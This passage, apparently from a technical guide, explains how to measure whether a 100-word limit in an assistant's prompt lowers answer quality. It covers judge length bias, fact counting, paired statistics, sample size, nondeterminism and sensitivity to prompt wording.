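| 100 words or fewer | 29 of 44 (66%) | 121 of 182 (66%) |
| More than 100 words | 131 of 156 (84%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| All messages | 160 of 200 (80%) | 136 of 200 (68%) |

The line lowers the score by 12 points overall but makes almost no difference among messages of similar length. The drop occurs because the line moves messages from the long group to the short one.

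If short messages score lower because they leave out warnings and failed tests, the 12-point loss is real and adjusting for length hides it. If they score lower only because the judge prefers long messages, users have lost nothing. Both cases would produce the same table of scores and lengths, so the company needs to measure what the messages contain to distinguish them.

The equal-length figure also mixes the effect of the line with differences between the tasks. Without the line, most short messages probably describe small changes that need little explanation, but with it, the short messages also include large changes described in only 100 words. A regression has a related problem. The line shortens nearly every message, so few pairs have messages of equal length, and the estimate at equal length depends heavily on the regression formula.

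Adjusting for length can even reward an assistant for giving up on requests. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting win rate was 3.7%, but a simple length adjustment raised it to 25.9% because it attributed the bad results to the answers' shortness. A safeguard in the published version reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the unadjusted rate. An instruction that made the assistant answer hard requests with a single line could have its score inflated in the same way.

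### Trivial bans that shorten answers

Unlike a word limit, the instructions in *One Token Away from Collapse* had nothing to do with length, but they still made answers much shorter. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 questions, such as "Explain gradient descent in simple terms", and added one of eight bans to each. The bans covered commas, colons, semicolons, bulleted or numbered lists, the word "the", linking words such as "however", and two combinations (commas with colons, and commas with lists). A judge saw the answers with and without the ban side by side, in random order, and scored each from 1 to 10 for comprehensiveness.

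| Model | Change in comprehensiveness | Pairs won by the answer without the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −17.4% | 78.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −25.9% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −31.0% | 99.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −34.7% | 99.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B | −37.7% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −37.9% | 99.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −48.1% | 99.7% |

GPT-4o gave these scores. The study's headline range of 14% to 48% also includes a smaller loss that another judge, GPT-4o-mini, found for Mistral. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked the three models it judged in the same order, with losses from 18% to 49%.

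The comma ban had some of the worst effects. It cut Llama-3.1-8B's average answer from 685 tokens to 297 and lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's score by 71%. More ordinary instructions also had large effects. Telling Qwen-2.5-7B not to open with phrases such as "Certainly!" shortened its answers from 448 words to 113 and lowered its score by 40%. Asking it for a professional tone lowered its score by 20%.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues attribute the losses to instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. They suggest that it teaches models a few templates for detailed answers, which the models can't use when a common token is banned. Before instruction tuning, the bans changed the scores of three of these models by +7%, −8% and −11%. But even without the bans, the untuned models scored only about 6 out of 10, compared with 8 or 9 after tuning, so their scores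 had less room to fall.

### Whether the answers lost content

A judge that favours length or lists could produce results like these even if the shorter answers contained just as much, so Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues made several further checks.

The first method was to count claims, which gives a score that neither padding nor formatting can raise. GPT-4o listed the factual claims in each unrestricted answer, then checked which ones also appeared in the answer written under the ban. Across 192 pairs, the restricted answers kept 49.8% of the claims and 49.0% of the length. With lists banned, they kept 89% of the length but only 58% of the claims.

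However, the experiment has no repeat run without a ban. A model that answers the same question twice will choose somewhat different facts each time, and the study doesn't report how many claims would survive that. Repetition alone could remove many of them. Under the list ban, Mistral's answers were slightly longer than before but contained only 59% of the original claims. Llama-3.1-8B kept 55% to 62% of its claims under every ban, although its answers kept between 49% and 92% of their length. If a second answer without a ban kept 65% of the claims (an illustrative figure), the bans would account for a loss of about 15 points, not 50. The count also ignores any new facts in the answers written under a ban.

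Ten people with graduate-level training in science or engineering compared 960 pairs without knowing which answer was written under the ban. The comprehensiveness scores they gave fell by 17% for Mistral, 27% for Llama-3.1-8B and 47% for Qwen-2.5-7B, close to GPT-4o's figures. The study also reports that scores for information fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as scores for concision and readability, which you would not expect from a simple preference for length. But the information average leaves out correctness, which fell less. Including it lowers the ratio to between 1.3 and 2.0.

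The human ratings are the best evidence that the loss was not just a quirk of judge models. They are not independent of length, since the raters could see that one answer was a quarter as long as the other. The raters scored the shorter answers as less concise. This may be because they were told not to treat a short, empty answer as concise, but a poor overall impression may also have affected every score.

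### Single scores and side-by-side scores

The size of the loss depended heavily on how the judge scored the answers. When GPT-4o-mini scored Llama-3.1-8B's answers one at a time, the bans lowered quality by 3.5%, compared with 23.4% when it was given both answers together. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that single scoring misses most of the damage, because a short answer can look good until it is compared with one that covers much more.

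Side-by-side scoring may also exaggerate the difference. The unrestricted answers scored about 8.5 on their own and 9.2 beside a shorter answer, while the restricted ones scored about 8.2 on their own and 7.1 beside a longer answer. Pairing the answers raised the higher score and lowered the lower one, as would happen if the judge were emphasising the contrast. The human raters also saw the answers in pairs, so their agreement with the judge doesn't rule this out.

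The two methods also used different rubrics. The single-score rubric averaged informativeness, depth, clarity and helpfulness, and excluded formatting. The side-by-side rubric included comprehensiveness, counted "structured explanation" in an answer's favour, and required the judge to use the full scale. These differences must account for some of the gap between 3.5% and 23.4%, but only a test with the same rubric in both methods could show how much. The company can also have the judge compare pairs from its repeat run, to see how large a gap the judge reports between two messages written under the same prompt.

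A more comprehensive answer isn't always more useful. Someone who asks for a simple explanation of gradient descent may prefer a 300-token answer to a 685-token one. The judges also rated usefulness, but those ratings correlated at 0.94 to 1.00 with their ratings of comprehensiveness, which suggests that they hardly distinguished between the two. Human ratings of helpfulness fell about as much as comprehensiveness. But none of the raters had a real task to complete, so although the study shows that the answers covered less, it doesn't show how often this would have hurt a user.

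### Whether the models could have done better

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also tried two-pass generation, in which the model first answers freely and then rewrites its answer to obey the ban. They tested this on ten questions, with the bans on commas and "the".

| Model | Length kept in one pass | Length kept in two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 91% |
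| Qwen-2.5-7B | 13% | 59% |

In one example, Qwen explained vaccines in 402 words with no ban, in 55 words when the word "the" was banned, and in 323 words when it rewrote its first answer without "the". It could therefore obey the ban and still give a detailed explanation, so most of the shortening was a side effect rather than an unavoidable result of the instruction.

These recovery figures measure length, not quality. The rewriting prompt told the model to stay comprehensive, but the one-pass prompt did not. Adding the same request to the one-pass prompt would show how much of the recovery depends on the second pass.

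To further support the claim that the models plan a short answer in advance, the researchers predicted answer length from each model's internal state just before it began to write. The predictions explained 51% to 94% of the variation in length and were most accurate for the models that lost the most. But the data mixed prompts with and without bans, so where bans made answers much shorter, a predictor could do well just by detecting the ban. This result therefore adds little to the behavioral results.

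All seven models are small or old by late 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on current frontier models. Greater size did not reduce the loss within the study, where the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost more than the 8-billion one. Yoon and colleagues tested current models on IFBench, and adding a constraint lowered judged quality in every one. Their constraints were more demanding than a ban on commas, so a frontier model might still follow a trivial ban without any loss. The loss in the company's own assistant could differ from the study's 14% to 48%, so the company has to measure it.

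### Measuring content and reporting the results

Counting facts is the most direct way to find out whether shorter messages leave something out. The list of facts should not come from either arm's messages, because that would favour the arm that supplied it. The company can instead build a list for each task from the code changes and test results, covering what changed, which tests failed and what the user must do next. A judge then checks each message for each fact. The 200 tasks might give these illustrative results:

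| | Needed facts stated, of 600 | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 540 (90%) | 24 |
| Repeat run without the line | 537 (90%) | 25 |
| With the line | 492 (82%) | 15 |

The company should count false statements too, because shorter messages contain fewer claims and so fewer chances to be wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model whose answers instead grew during training, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The longer answers satisfied more of the rubric items that required something to be present, but each added claim brought some risk of error. Facts also differ in importance, so the company should report missing warnings about deleted data separately from missing file names.

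The company can control for formatting by converting the messages in both arms to plain text before the judge sees them. This is more reliable than having the judge reason step by step before its verdict, which in Soumik's tests only reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for Markdown from 0.76 to 0.60. But headings and lists can help a reader, and tables may become unreadable without their markup, so the company should also score the original messages and have people check some of the pairs where removing the markup changed the verdict.

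Another option is to compare only messages of similar length. Pairs that happen to match come mostly from tasks on which the line changed little, so it is better to generate pairs of similar length than to select them. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval that matches the length of the reference answers to that of the answers under test. The company can do something similar with two-pass generation, in which the assistant writes its message without the line and then shortens it to 100 words.

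Suppose the judge rates 80% of the original messages as good, 72% of the shortened ones and 68% of those written with the line. The last two groups are about equally long, so a preference for length should hardly affect the 4-point difference between them. The assistant could have avoided that loss while staying within the limit. The 8-point drop from the original messages to the shortened ones may reflect detail that doesn't fit into 100 words, the judge's preference for longer messages, or poor shortening. The count of needed facts can help distinguish these causes.

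The company should report the unadjusted result first, because it describes the messages users will receive, and put any length-adjusted result beside it. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) gives both scores for ten models, and its adjustment never restores points to an answer with a safety-critical error. The company could add a similar rule, so that a message that fails to mention deleted data gets no credit for being short.

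## Separating a real shift from sampling noise

With the 100-word line in its prompt, the company's assistant solved 134 of the 200 tasks instead of 140. Chance could produce a drop of that size in two ways. Sampling noise comes from the model's random choice of tokens on each run. Item noise comes from having tested these 200 tasks and not 200 others of the same kind, and it matters because users will bring tasks that weren't in the test.

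Item noise would remain even if the model always gave the same answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another gets 52. The first model could easily come out ahead on a different set of 100 questions, because the number a model gets right typically varies by about 5 from one set to the next.

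### How the two kinds of noise add up

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the score on item $i$ as $s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$. Here $x_i$ is the average score the model would get on that item over many runs, and $\epsilon_i$ is the luck of one run, with variance $\sigma_i^2$. The variance of the mean score over $n$ items is then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(x)+\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

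The first term is item noise and the second is sampling noise. Wang uses the same decomposition but calls the terms data noise and prediction noise.

Take the earlier illustration in which the assistant always solves 120 of the 200 tasks, solves 40 half the time and never solves the other 40. Its average pass rate is 0.70, and the two terms are

$$\operatorname{Var}(x)=\frac{120(0.3)^2+40(0.2)^2+40(0.7)^2}{200}=0.16, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]=\frac{40(0.25)}{200}=0.05$$

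Most of the variance in a single arm therefore comes from some tasks being harder than others. Pairing removes most of that part.

### The paired standard error

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side. For the mean difference between the arms,

$$\operatorname{SE}(\hat\Delta)=\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(y^{\text{with}})+\operatorname{Var}(y^{\text{without}})-2\operatorname{Cov}(y^{\text{with}},y^{\text{without}})}{n}}$$

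When both arms run the same tasks, their covariance is usually positive, because tasks that fail in one arm tend to fail in the other. This makes the standard error of the difference smaller than it would be with different tasks, where the covariance would be zero.

For pass-or-fail results the formula needs only two counts. Let $b$ be the number of tasks that pass only without the line and $c$ the number that pass only with it. The difference $d_i$ is −1 on the first group, +1 on the second and 0 everywhere else, so

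$$\operatorname{SE}(\hat\Delta)=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

In the company's test, $b$ was 14 and $c$ was 8, which gives a standard error of 2.3 points. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 7.6 points to a gain of 1.6, so even with the paired analysis, it's unclear whether the line did any harm. If the company had ignored the pairing, the standard error would have been 4.6 points and the interval would have run from −12.1 to +6.1. If the line had instead broken six tasks and fixed none, the paired interval would have run from −5.4 to −0.6.

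In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) measured the benefit of pairing on 40 comparisons between small open models. The paired analysis needed fewer items in all 40, by a median factor of 2.15.

Running each item several times and averaging the results reduces sampling noise as well. Wang shows the combined benefit on HumanEval, for two models that each solve about half of the problems:

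| Analysis | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 2–4 points |

Averaging helps so much after pairing because most of the remaining noise is usually sampling noise. Wang found this across many benchmarks. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from item noise was typically less than half the standard error from sampling noise. These benchmarks have right and wrong answers, so the finding may not hold for quality scores.

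### A yes-or-no example and McNemar's test

Suppose the company also has 500 coding questions that its assistant answers right or wrong (illustrative figures):

| | Right with the line | Wrong with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the line | 360 | 40 |
| Wrong without the line | 25 | 75 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 77%. The standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{500}\sqrt{65-\frac{15^2}{500}}\approx 0.016$$

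or about 1.6 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −6.1 to +0.1. Without pairing, the standard error would be 2.6 points.

McNemar's test uses only the 65 questions on which the result changed. If the line makes no difference, each of those questions was as likely to change in one direction as in the other, so the split should look like 65 tosses of a fair coin. The test statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(40-25)^2}{65}\approx 3.46$$

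Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 6% of the time. This probability is the p-value, and many researchers call a result significant if it is below 5%. Calculating the coin-toss probabilities exactly gives about 8%. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library that switches to the exact calculation when fewer than 25 items changed. The company's programming test had 22 changes, and the exact p-value for a split of 14 to 8 is 29%. It is 3% for a split of 6 to 0.

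*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses McNemar's test to compare single prompt constraints with combinations of them on the same 164 programming problems. It also reports $b/c$, the ratio of losses to gains, with an interval. In the example above, this ratio is 1.6.

A one-sided test counts only splits that favour harm, which halves the exact p-value to about 4% and makes the same result significant. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use this test in *When LLMs get significantly worse* because they want to detect only losses. The company could do the same if it decided beforehand to treat any gain as no effect. But a word limit can also improve accuracy, so the two-sided test suits the company better. Choosing between the tests after seeing the result would make false alarms more common than the 5% threshold implies.

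The p-value is not the probability that the line is harmless. A p-value of 6% or 8% also does not show that the line is safe, because the interval still includes a loss of 6 points. Showing that a loss is acceptably small requires a different test, with the largest acceptable loss set in advance.

The direction of changes in results matters more than their number. Kübler and colleagues tested lower-precision versions of Llama-3.1 8B on 25,282 questions. One version changed the result on 9.0% of the questions and lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, far more than chance would explain. Another changed the result on 8.7%, but the gains and losses cancelled out. A rule that rejected any version with many changed results would have rejected both.

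### What a repeat run adds

McNemar's test shows whether the split is more uneven than chance would produce, but not how much of the noise the company could remove with more runs. Running the unchanged prompt a second time gives an estimate of that amount. Suppose that on the same 500 questions, 28 answers go from right to wrong and 27 from wrong to right. The number of correct answers falls only from 400 to 399, so the totals suggest almost no noise, although 55 results changed.

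The company should therefore use the results on individual questions to estimate sampling noise. Wang simulated 100 questions with five runs each and estimated the noise in two ways. The estimate from the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the individual results.

Two runs of the same prompt on the same questions have no item noise between them, because nothing about the questions or the prompt differs. The variance of their difference is all sampling noise:

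$$\operatorname{Var}(d^{\text{repeat}})=2\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]\approx\frac{55}{500}=0.11$$

With the line, the variance of the difference was about 0.129. If the line doesn't change how random the assistant's answers are, about 0.11 of that is sampling noise. The remaining 0.019 is item noise, which means the line affects some questions differently from others. This split is rough because the counts of 55 and 65 are subject to chance.

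If the company ran each question five times in each arm, sampling noise would fall to a fifth. The standard error would then be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.019+0.11/5}{500}}\approx 0.009$$

or 0.9 points. If the loss were still 3 points, the interval would run from about −4.8 to −1.2, and the company could be fairly confident that the line did harm.

Rerunning the same questions, however many times, can't show how results would vary on new ones. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents, for reporting confidence intervals that include only the variation between runs. Those intervals apply only to a model's performance on the benchmark's own tasks, not to its performance on similar tasks.

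### How many tasks the test needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect a true effect of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%, which requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors in a two-sided test at the 5% level. If the true effect were 1.96 standard errors, the average result would be right at the threshold for significance. If it were 0.84 standard errors larger, 80% of results would be above the threshold.

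Miller's formula for the number of items uses this sum:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the effect to detect, $\omega^2$ is the item noise in the difference, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the sampling noise in each arm, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of runs per item in each arm. Solving for $\delta$ gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true change that a test of a given size would usually detect.

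A company that has no data yet can use Wang's rule of thumb. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, the variance of the paired difference with one run per item was usually close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the accuracy. At 80% accuracy that is 0.16, so detecting a 3-point drop takes

$$n\approx\frac{2.8^2\times 0.16}{0.03^2}\approx 1{,}400$$

items with one run in each arm. With 500 items, the minimum detectable effect is about 5 points.

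Comparing one model with and without an extra line in its prompt may take fewer questions than comparing two different models. Different questions are hard for different models, which adds noise to the comparison, but the same questions will usually be hard for one model with or without the line. In the example with 500 questions, the variance was 0.129 instead of 0.16, which lowers the number needed from 1,400 to about 1,100. If the line changed only 5% of the results, about 430 would be enough. Kübler and colleagues point out that, for this reason, you can't calculate the number of questions needed from the size of the loss alone. A 3-point loss is easier to detect if few other results change.

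The company's programming test was much too small. With 200 tasks and a standard error of 2.3 points, its minimum detectable effect was 6.5 points. If the line lowered the score by 3 points, the test had only about a 25% chance of finding a significant difference. Any significant loss would also have been an overestimate, because a measured loss had to be at least about 4.6 points to be significant.

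Anthropic's first tests of its own word limit found no loss, which might also be due to low statistical power. The tests could instead have been large enough but contained the wrong tasks.

Sample-size calculators can give the wrong number for paired tests. Kotawala worked through a comparison of 65% with 60% accuracy that required 1,028 items. Three of five common formulas and tools led to 515 when the user took their number for an unpaired test and applied the usual correction for correlation. The unpaired numbers are correct for each arm, but the correction leaves out the variance of the second arm. Calculating the sample size directly from the variance of the differences avoids the mistake.

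The company should also set the number of tasks before it looks at the results. If it checks after every batch and stops as soon as the p-value drops below 5%, it will raise false alarms too often. Some tests allow continuous checking, but the one tested in Kotawala's data needed about 2.15 times as many items.

### More runs or more tasks

The company can raise the power of its programming test by writing new tasks or by running the old ones more often. In the earlier repeat run, 19 of the 200 results changed, which puts the sampling noise in the difference at about 0.095 out of a total variance of 0.109. From these illustrative figures,

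| Tasks | Runs of each task per arm | Total runs | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 400 | 6.5 points |
| 200 | 5 | 2,000 | 3.6 points |
| 200 | 10 | 4,000 | 3.0 points |
| 950 | 1 | 1,900 | 3.0 points |

Adding new tasks reduces both item noise and sampling noise, so a run on a new task helps more than another run on an existing one. Repeat runs reduce only sampling noise, and they soon stop helping once item noise is the larger of the two. But someone has to write each new programming task and its hidden tests, while a repeat run takes only computing time, so running each existing task five times is probably the best first step.

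If the company runs each of the 200 tasks five times, it should average the runs for each task and then calculate the standard error across the 200 averages. Treating the 1,000 runs as 1,000 separate tasks would make the confidence interval too narrow, because five runs of one hard task aren't five independent pieces of evidence about hard tasks in general.

The company can also do fewer runs by leaving out tasks whose results never change. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 8B ten times on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions, and found that 5,604 questions got the same score every time. The remaining questions included 89% of the results that changed in a later comparison with a less precise version of the model. The smaller test is good for detecting a loss but exaggerates its size, because the lost answers are divided by fewer questions. The company needs the full set to report the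 size of the loss.

An average over runs may not be the right measure if the product makes several attempts. Wang imagines one model that solves every task 10% of the time and another that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. The second has the higher average, 50% against 10%, but if a reliable checker can pick out a correct attempt, the first can eventually solve every task and the second only half. This partly applies to a coding assistant that retries until its tests pass, so the company should score the final result after all retries.

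### Tasks that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that the tasks are independent. Many tests contain groups of related tasks, such as several questions about the same text, and a model that misreads the text may get all of them wrong. Miller found that accounting for these groups made the standard errors of Anthropic models' scores about three times as large on DROP, a reading test, and 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in many languages. On another reading test, RACE-H, the increase was only 10%.

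For a paired comparison, the clustered standard error is

$$\operatorname{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{i\in g}(d_i-\hat\Delta)\Big)^2}$$

where $g$ runs over the groups. The formula adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them, so the standard error grows when the tasks in a group deviate in the same direction.

Pairing already removes much of the effect of the difficulty that tasks in a group share, but the line may still affect those tasks in similar ways. Suppose the company's 200 tasks come from 20 codebases, ten from each, and the differences within a codebase have a correlation of 0.1. The variance then grows by a factor of $1+(10-1)\times 0.1=1.9$, and the standard error rises from 2.3 to 3.2 points.

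Even a weak correlation within groups matters when the groups are large. Kotawala compared two models that were 6.6 points apart on MMLU-Pro. If the questions were independent, 432 would have been enough to detect that gap. Allowing for correlation within subjects raised the requirement to 13,621, more than the whole test contains, because the gap came mainly from particular subjects. That estimate is rough because the test covers only 14 subjects, but the company could have the same problem if most of its tasks came from a few codebases. It would learn more from one task in each of 50 new codebases than from 50 more tasks in an old one.

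### Why temperature 0 does not remove the noise

Rounding makes a model's answers vary even when the temperature is set to 0 to remove sampling noise. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0 on a computer, while subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

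Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to the load on the server. The load determines the size of each batch, which affects the order of the additions. The same batch would give the same answers every time, but the load keeps changing. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed doesn't solve this, because the seed controls only the random draw of tokens, not the rounding.

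The rounding errors are tiny, so they matter mostly when no token has a probability close to 1. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation in token probabilities between runs was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. This variation can also affect answers at temperatures above 0.

The effect on scores ranges from small to very large. When Kübler and colleagues repeated the same command with Llama-3.1 8B, 1.3% of the results changed and accuracy moved by 0.02 points. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. The standard deviation of accuracy was about 1 point on MATH500, but it reached 9 points for one reasoning model on AIME'24, which has only 30 problems. That model also writes long answers, which give an early difference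 more room to grow. Using higher numerical precision almost eliminated the variation, but customers of a hosted model usually can't choose the precision.

*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, uses temperature 0 for some tasks because it greatly reduces, but doesn't eliminate, the variation between runs. That is useful for tracking down a bug. But Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get a more precise score, because this can turn sampling noise into item noise. Suppose the assistant answers one question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At temperature 0, it may always get the first right and the second wrong, and extra runs won't average that out.

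Miller calculates the effect of lowering the temperature for true-or-false questions on which the probability of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, item noise has a variance of 1/12 and sampling noise has a variance of 1/6. At temperature 0, sampling noise disappears, but item noise, which extra runs can't reduce, triples to 1/4, so the total stays the same. This calculation is for one model's score, but Wang saw a similar shift in paired comparisons on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Sampling noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and item noise was larger at 0.2, with about the same total.

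Lowering the temperature can also change the average score, and the company wants to know what its users will see at the normal setting. Some models don't allow a lower temperature. Anthropic's *migration guide* states that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 return an error for any temperature other than the default.

### Noise in open-ended answers

For graded scores, such as a judge's rating from 0 to 3, the company can calculate the difference for each task and use the same paired standard error. Chance variation can be large when a request has many good answers. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models to list uses for a plastic bottle, running each of ten versions of the prompt 100 times on every model at its default settings. The table shows how much of the variance in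 the results came from each source.

| Source of variance | Originality of the ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Choice of prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Prompts affecting models differently | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Chance, with the same model and prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Chance made up between 10% and 34% of the variance, but these shares depend on which models and prompts the researchers included. A team that tests prompts on a single model has no variance from the choice of model. Without that variance, the average share due to chance rises to about 18% for originality and 69% for the number of ideas. With one answer per prompt, a difference in originality would often reflect the prompt, but a difference in the number of ideas would mostly be due to chance.

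## Checking that the effect does not depend on one wording

"Keep the final response to 100 words or fewer" and "Use at most 100 words in the final response" ask for the same thing, but a model may write slightly different code after each. If the company tests the 100-word line in only one wording, it measures the effect of the limit plus an accidental effect of the phrasing. More tasks and more runs make that measurement more precise, but they don't separate the two effects, because every run uses the same wording.

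### How much wording matters

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites two 2024 studies on this problem. Sclar and colleagues found that formatting choices alone could change a model's accuracy by up to 76 points. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that the models' ranking depended on the prompt's wording.

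Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of this sensitivity to wording comes from rigid scoring. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and compared the usual scoring with scoring by a judge model that was given the correct answer. For multiple-choice questions, the usual method compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options instead of reading its reply. These probabilities can be misleading if the model was about to phrase its answer differently. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under this method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points with this method and 0.5 points with the judge.

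Two further results support their explanation. One mathematics benchmark's usual scorer already recognises equivalent answers, and accuracy there was about as stable with that scorer as with the judge. Using the judge also reduced the variation for Llama-2-7B, an older model, from 14 points to 1.8, so the stability is not just a result of newer models being better.

However, the remaining variation is large enough to matter here. Across the seven models, judge-scored accuracy on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 2 points between templates. That hardly affects a ranking of models 10 points apart, but it could account for much of a 3-point side effect.

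Stable averages can also hide changes in individual answers. People checked a sample of 50 questions from each benchmark and found that 27% of them got a right answer under some templates and a wrong one under others. Different tasks may therefore fail under different wordings of the line.

Nobody seems to have replied directly to Hua and colleagues with current models. The closest test is *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which paraphrased the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks in three ways. The worst paraphrase lowered accuracy by an average of 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.7 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and between 0 and 1.2 for six open models. Picking the worst of three paraphrases exaggerates the loss, and part of it may be chance because the researchers ran each version only once. Their scorer also accepted only answers inside a special tag,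 so GPT-5 may have lost some points for leaving out the tag, which is the kind of error Hua and colleagues describe.

Another explanation is that many of the prompts in these studies are too vague. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten prompts that stated the task and the possible answers with ten that did not. For a small Llama model on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the fuller prompts cut the standard deviation between prompts from 14.4 points to 0.6. On a set of news articles, though, they gave lower and more variable accuracy. If vagueness is part of the problem, results for "be brief" will probably vary more between wordings than results for a numerical limit.

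Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, reworded requests that contained a checkable constraint, such as a minimum length. GPT-5 met the constraints in 95.9% of the original requests, but met them in the original and all three rewordings only 90.4% of the time. Running one wording four times would also produce some failures, so rewording explains at most part of this gap. Adherence can therefore depend on wording too, which is another reason to measure it separately for each version of the line.

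### Running several wordings on every task

The remedy is to write several versions of the target instruction and run all of them on every task. Suppose there are $k$ wordings and $n$ tasks, with $r$ runs of each task under each wording. The company also runs the prompt without the line $kr$ times on each task, so that both arms have the same number of runs. The variance of the average effect is then approximately

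$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\Delta)=\frac{\sigma_w^2}{k}+\frac{\omega^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_s^2}{nkr}$$

Here $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of the true effect across wordings, $\omega^2$ is the item noise in the difference between the arms, and $\sigma_s^2$ is the sampling noise in the difference between one run with the line and one without it. Messing's version has an extra term for wordings that affect some tasks more than others. With one run per wording, that term has the same divisor as the sampling noise, so it can be included in $\sigma_s^2$.

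Only the first term depends on the number of wordings alone. Suppose the effects of different wordings have a standard deviation of 2 points, and take the noise from the company's programming test (0.014 for items and 0.095 for sampling). The standard errors, in percentage points, are as follows (illustrative):

| Design | Total runs | Error from wording | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
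| One wording, 200 tasks, one run each | 400 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| One wording, 200 tasks, ten runs each | 4,000 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| One wording, 10,000 tasks, one run each | 20,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Ten wordings, 200 tasks, one run each | 4,000 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Ten wordings, each on 20 of the 200 tasks | 400 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

With one wording, the error can't fall below 2 points however many tasks the company runs. Using ten wordings reduces the part of the error that comes from wording to $2/\sqrt{10}\approx 0.6$ points. If the average loss were 3 points, 4,000 runs of a single wording would give a 95% interval from −7.5 to +1.5. Spreading those runs over ten wordings would narrow it to about −5.5 to −0.5.

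The option in the last row gives each task one of the ten wordings at random. This takes no more runs than the original test and still averages over the wordings, but with only 20 tasks per wording, the company would learn little about how the wordings differ.

Messing simulated what happens when researchers ignore this term. The usual 95% interval, based on a single choice of wording, judge and temperature, contained the true value 45% of the time with 20 items but only 5% of the time with 2,000, because adding items narrowed the interval without moving it closer to the true value. These percentages depend on the simulated effect sizes, which Messing made similar for the three choices. The equivalent figures for Messing's real data were 93% on MMLU, 80% for safety judgments and 49% for ratings of political ideology.

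### Measured shares of the variance

Wording can account for a small share of the variance in single scores but a large share of the variance in an average. When Messing had three models answer 200 MMLU questions under five wordings, wording accounted for about 0.5% of the variance in single scores, and differences between questions accounted for 43%. Averaging over 200 questions with one wording leaves the 0.5% unchanged, but shrinks the other 99.5% to about 0.5% if all of it averages out over questions. Wording would then account for about half of the variance in the average.

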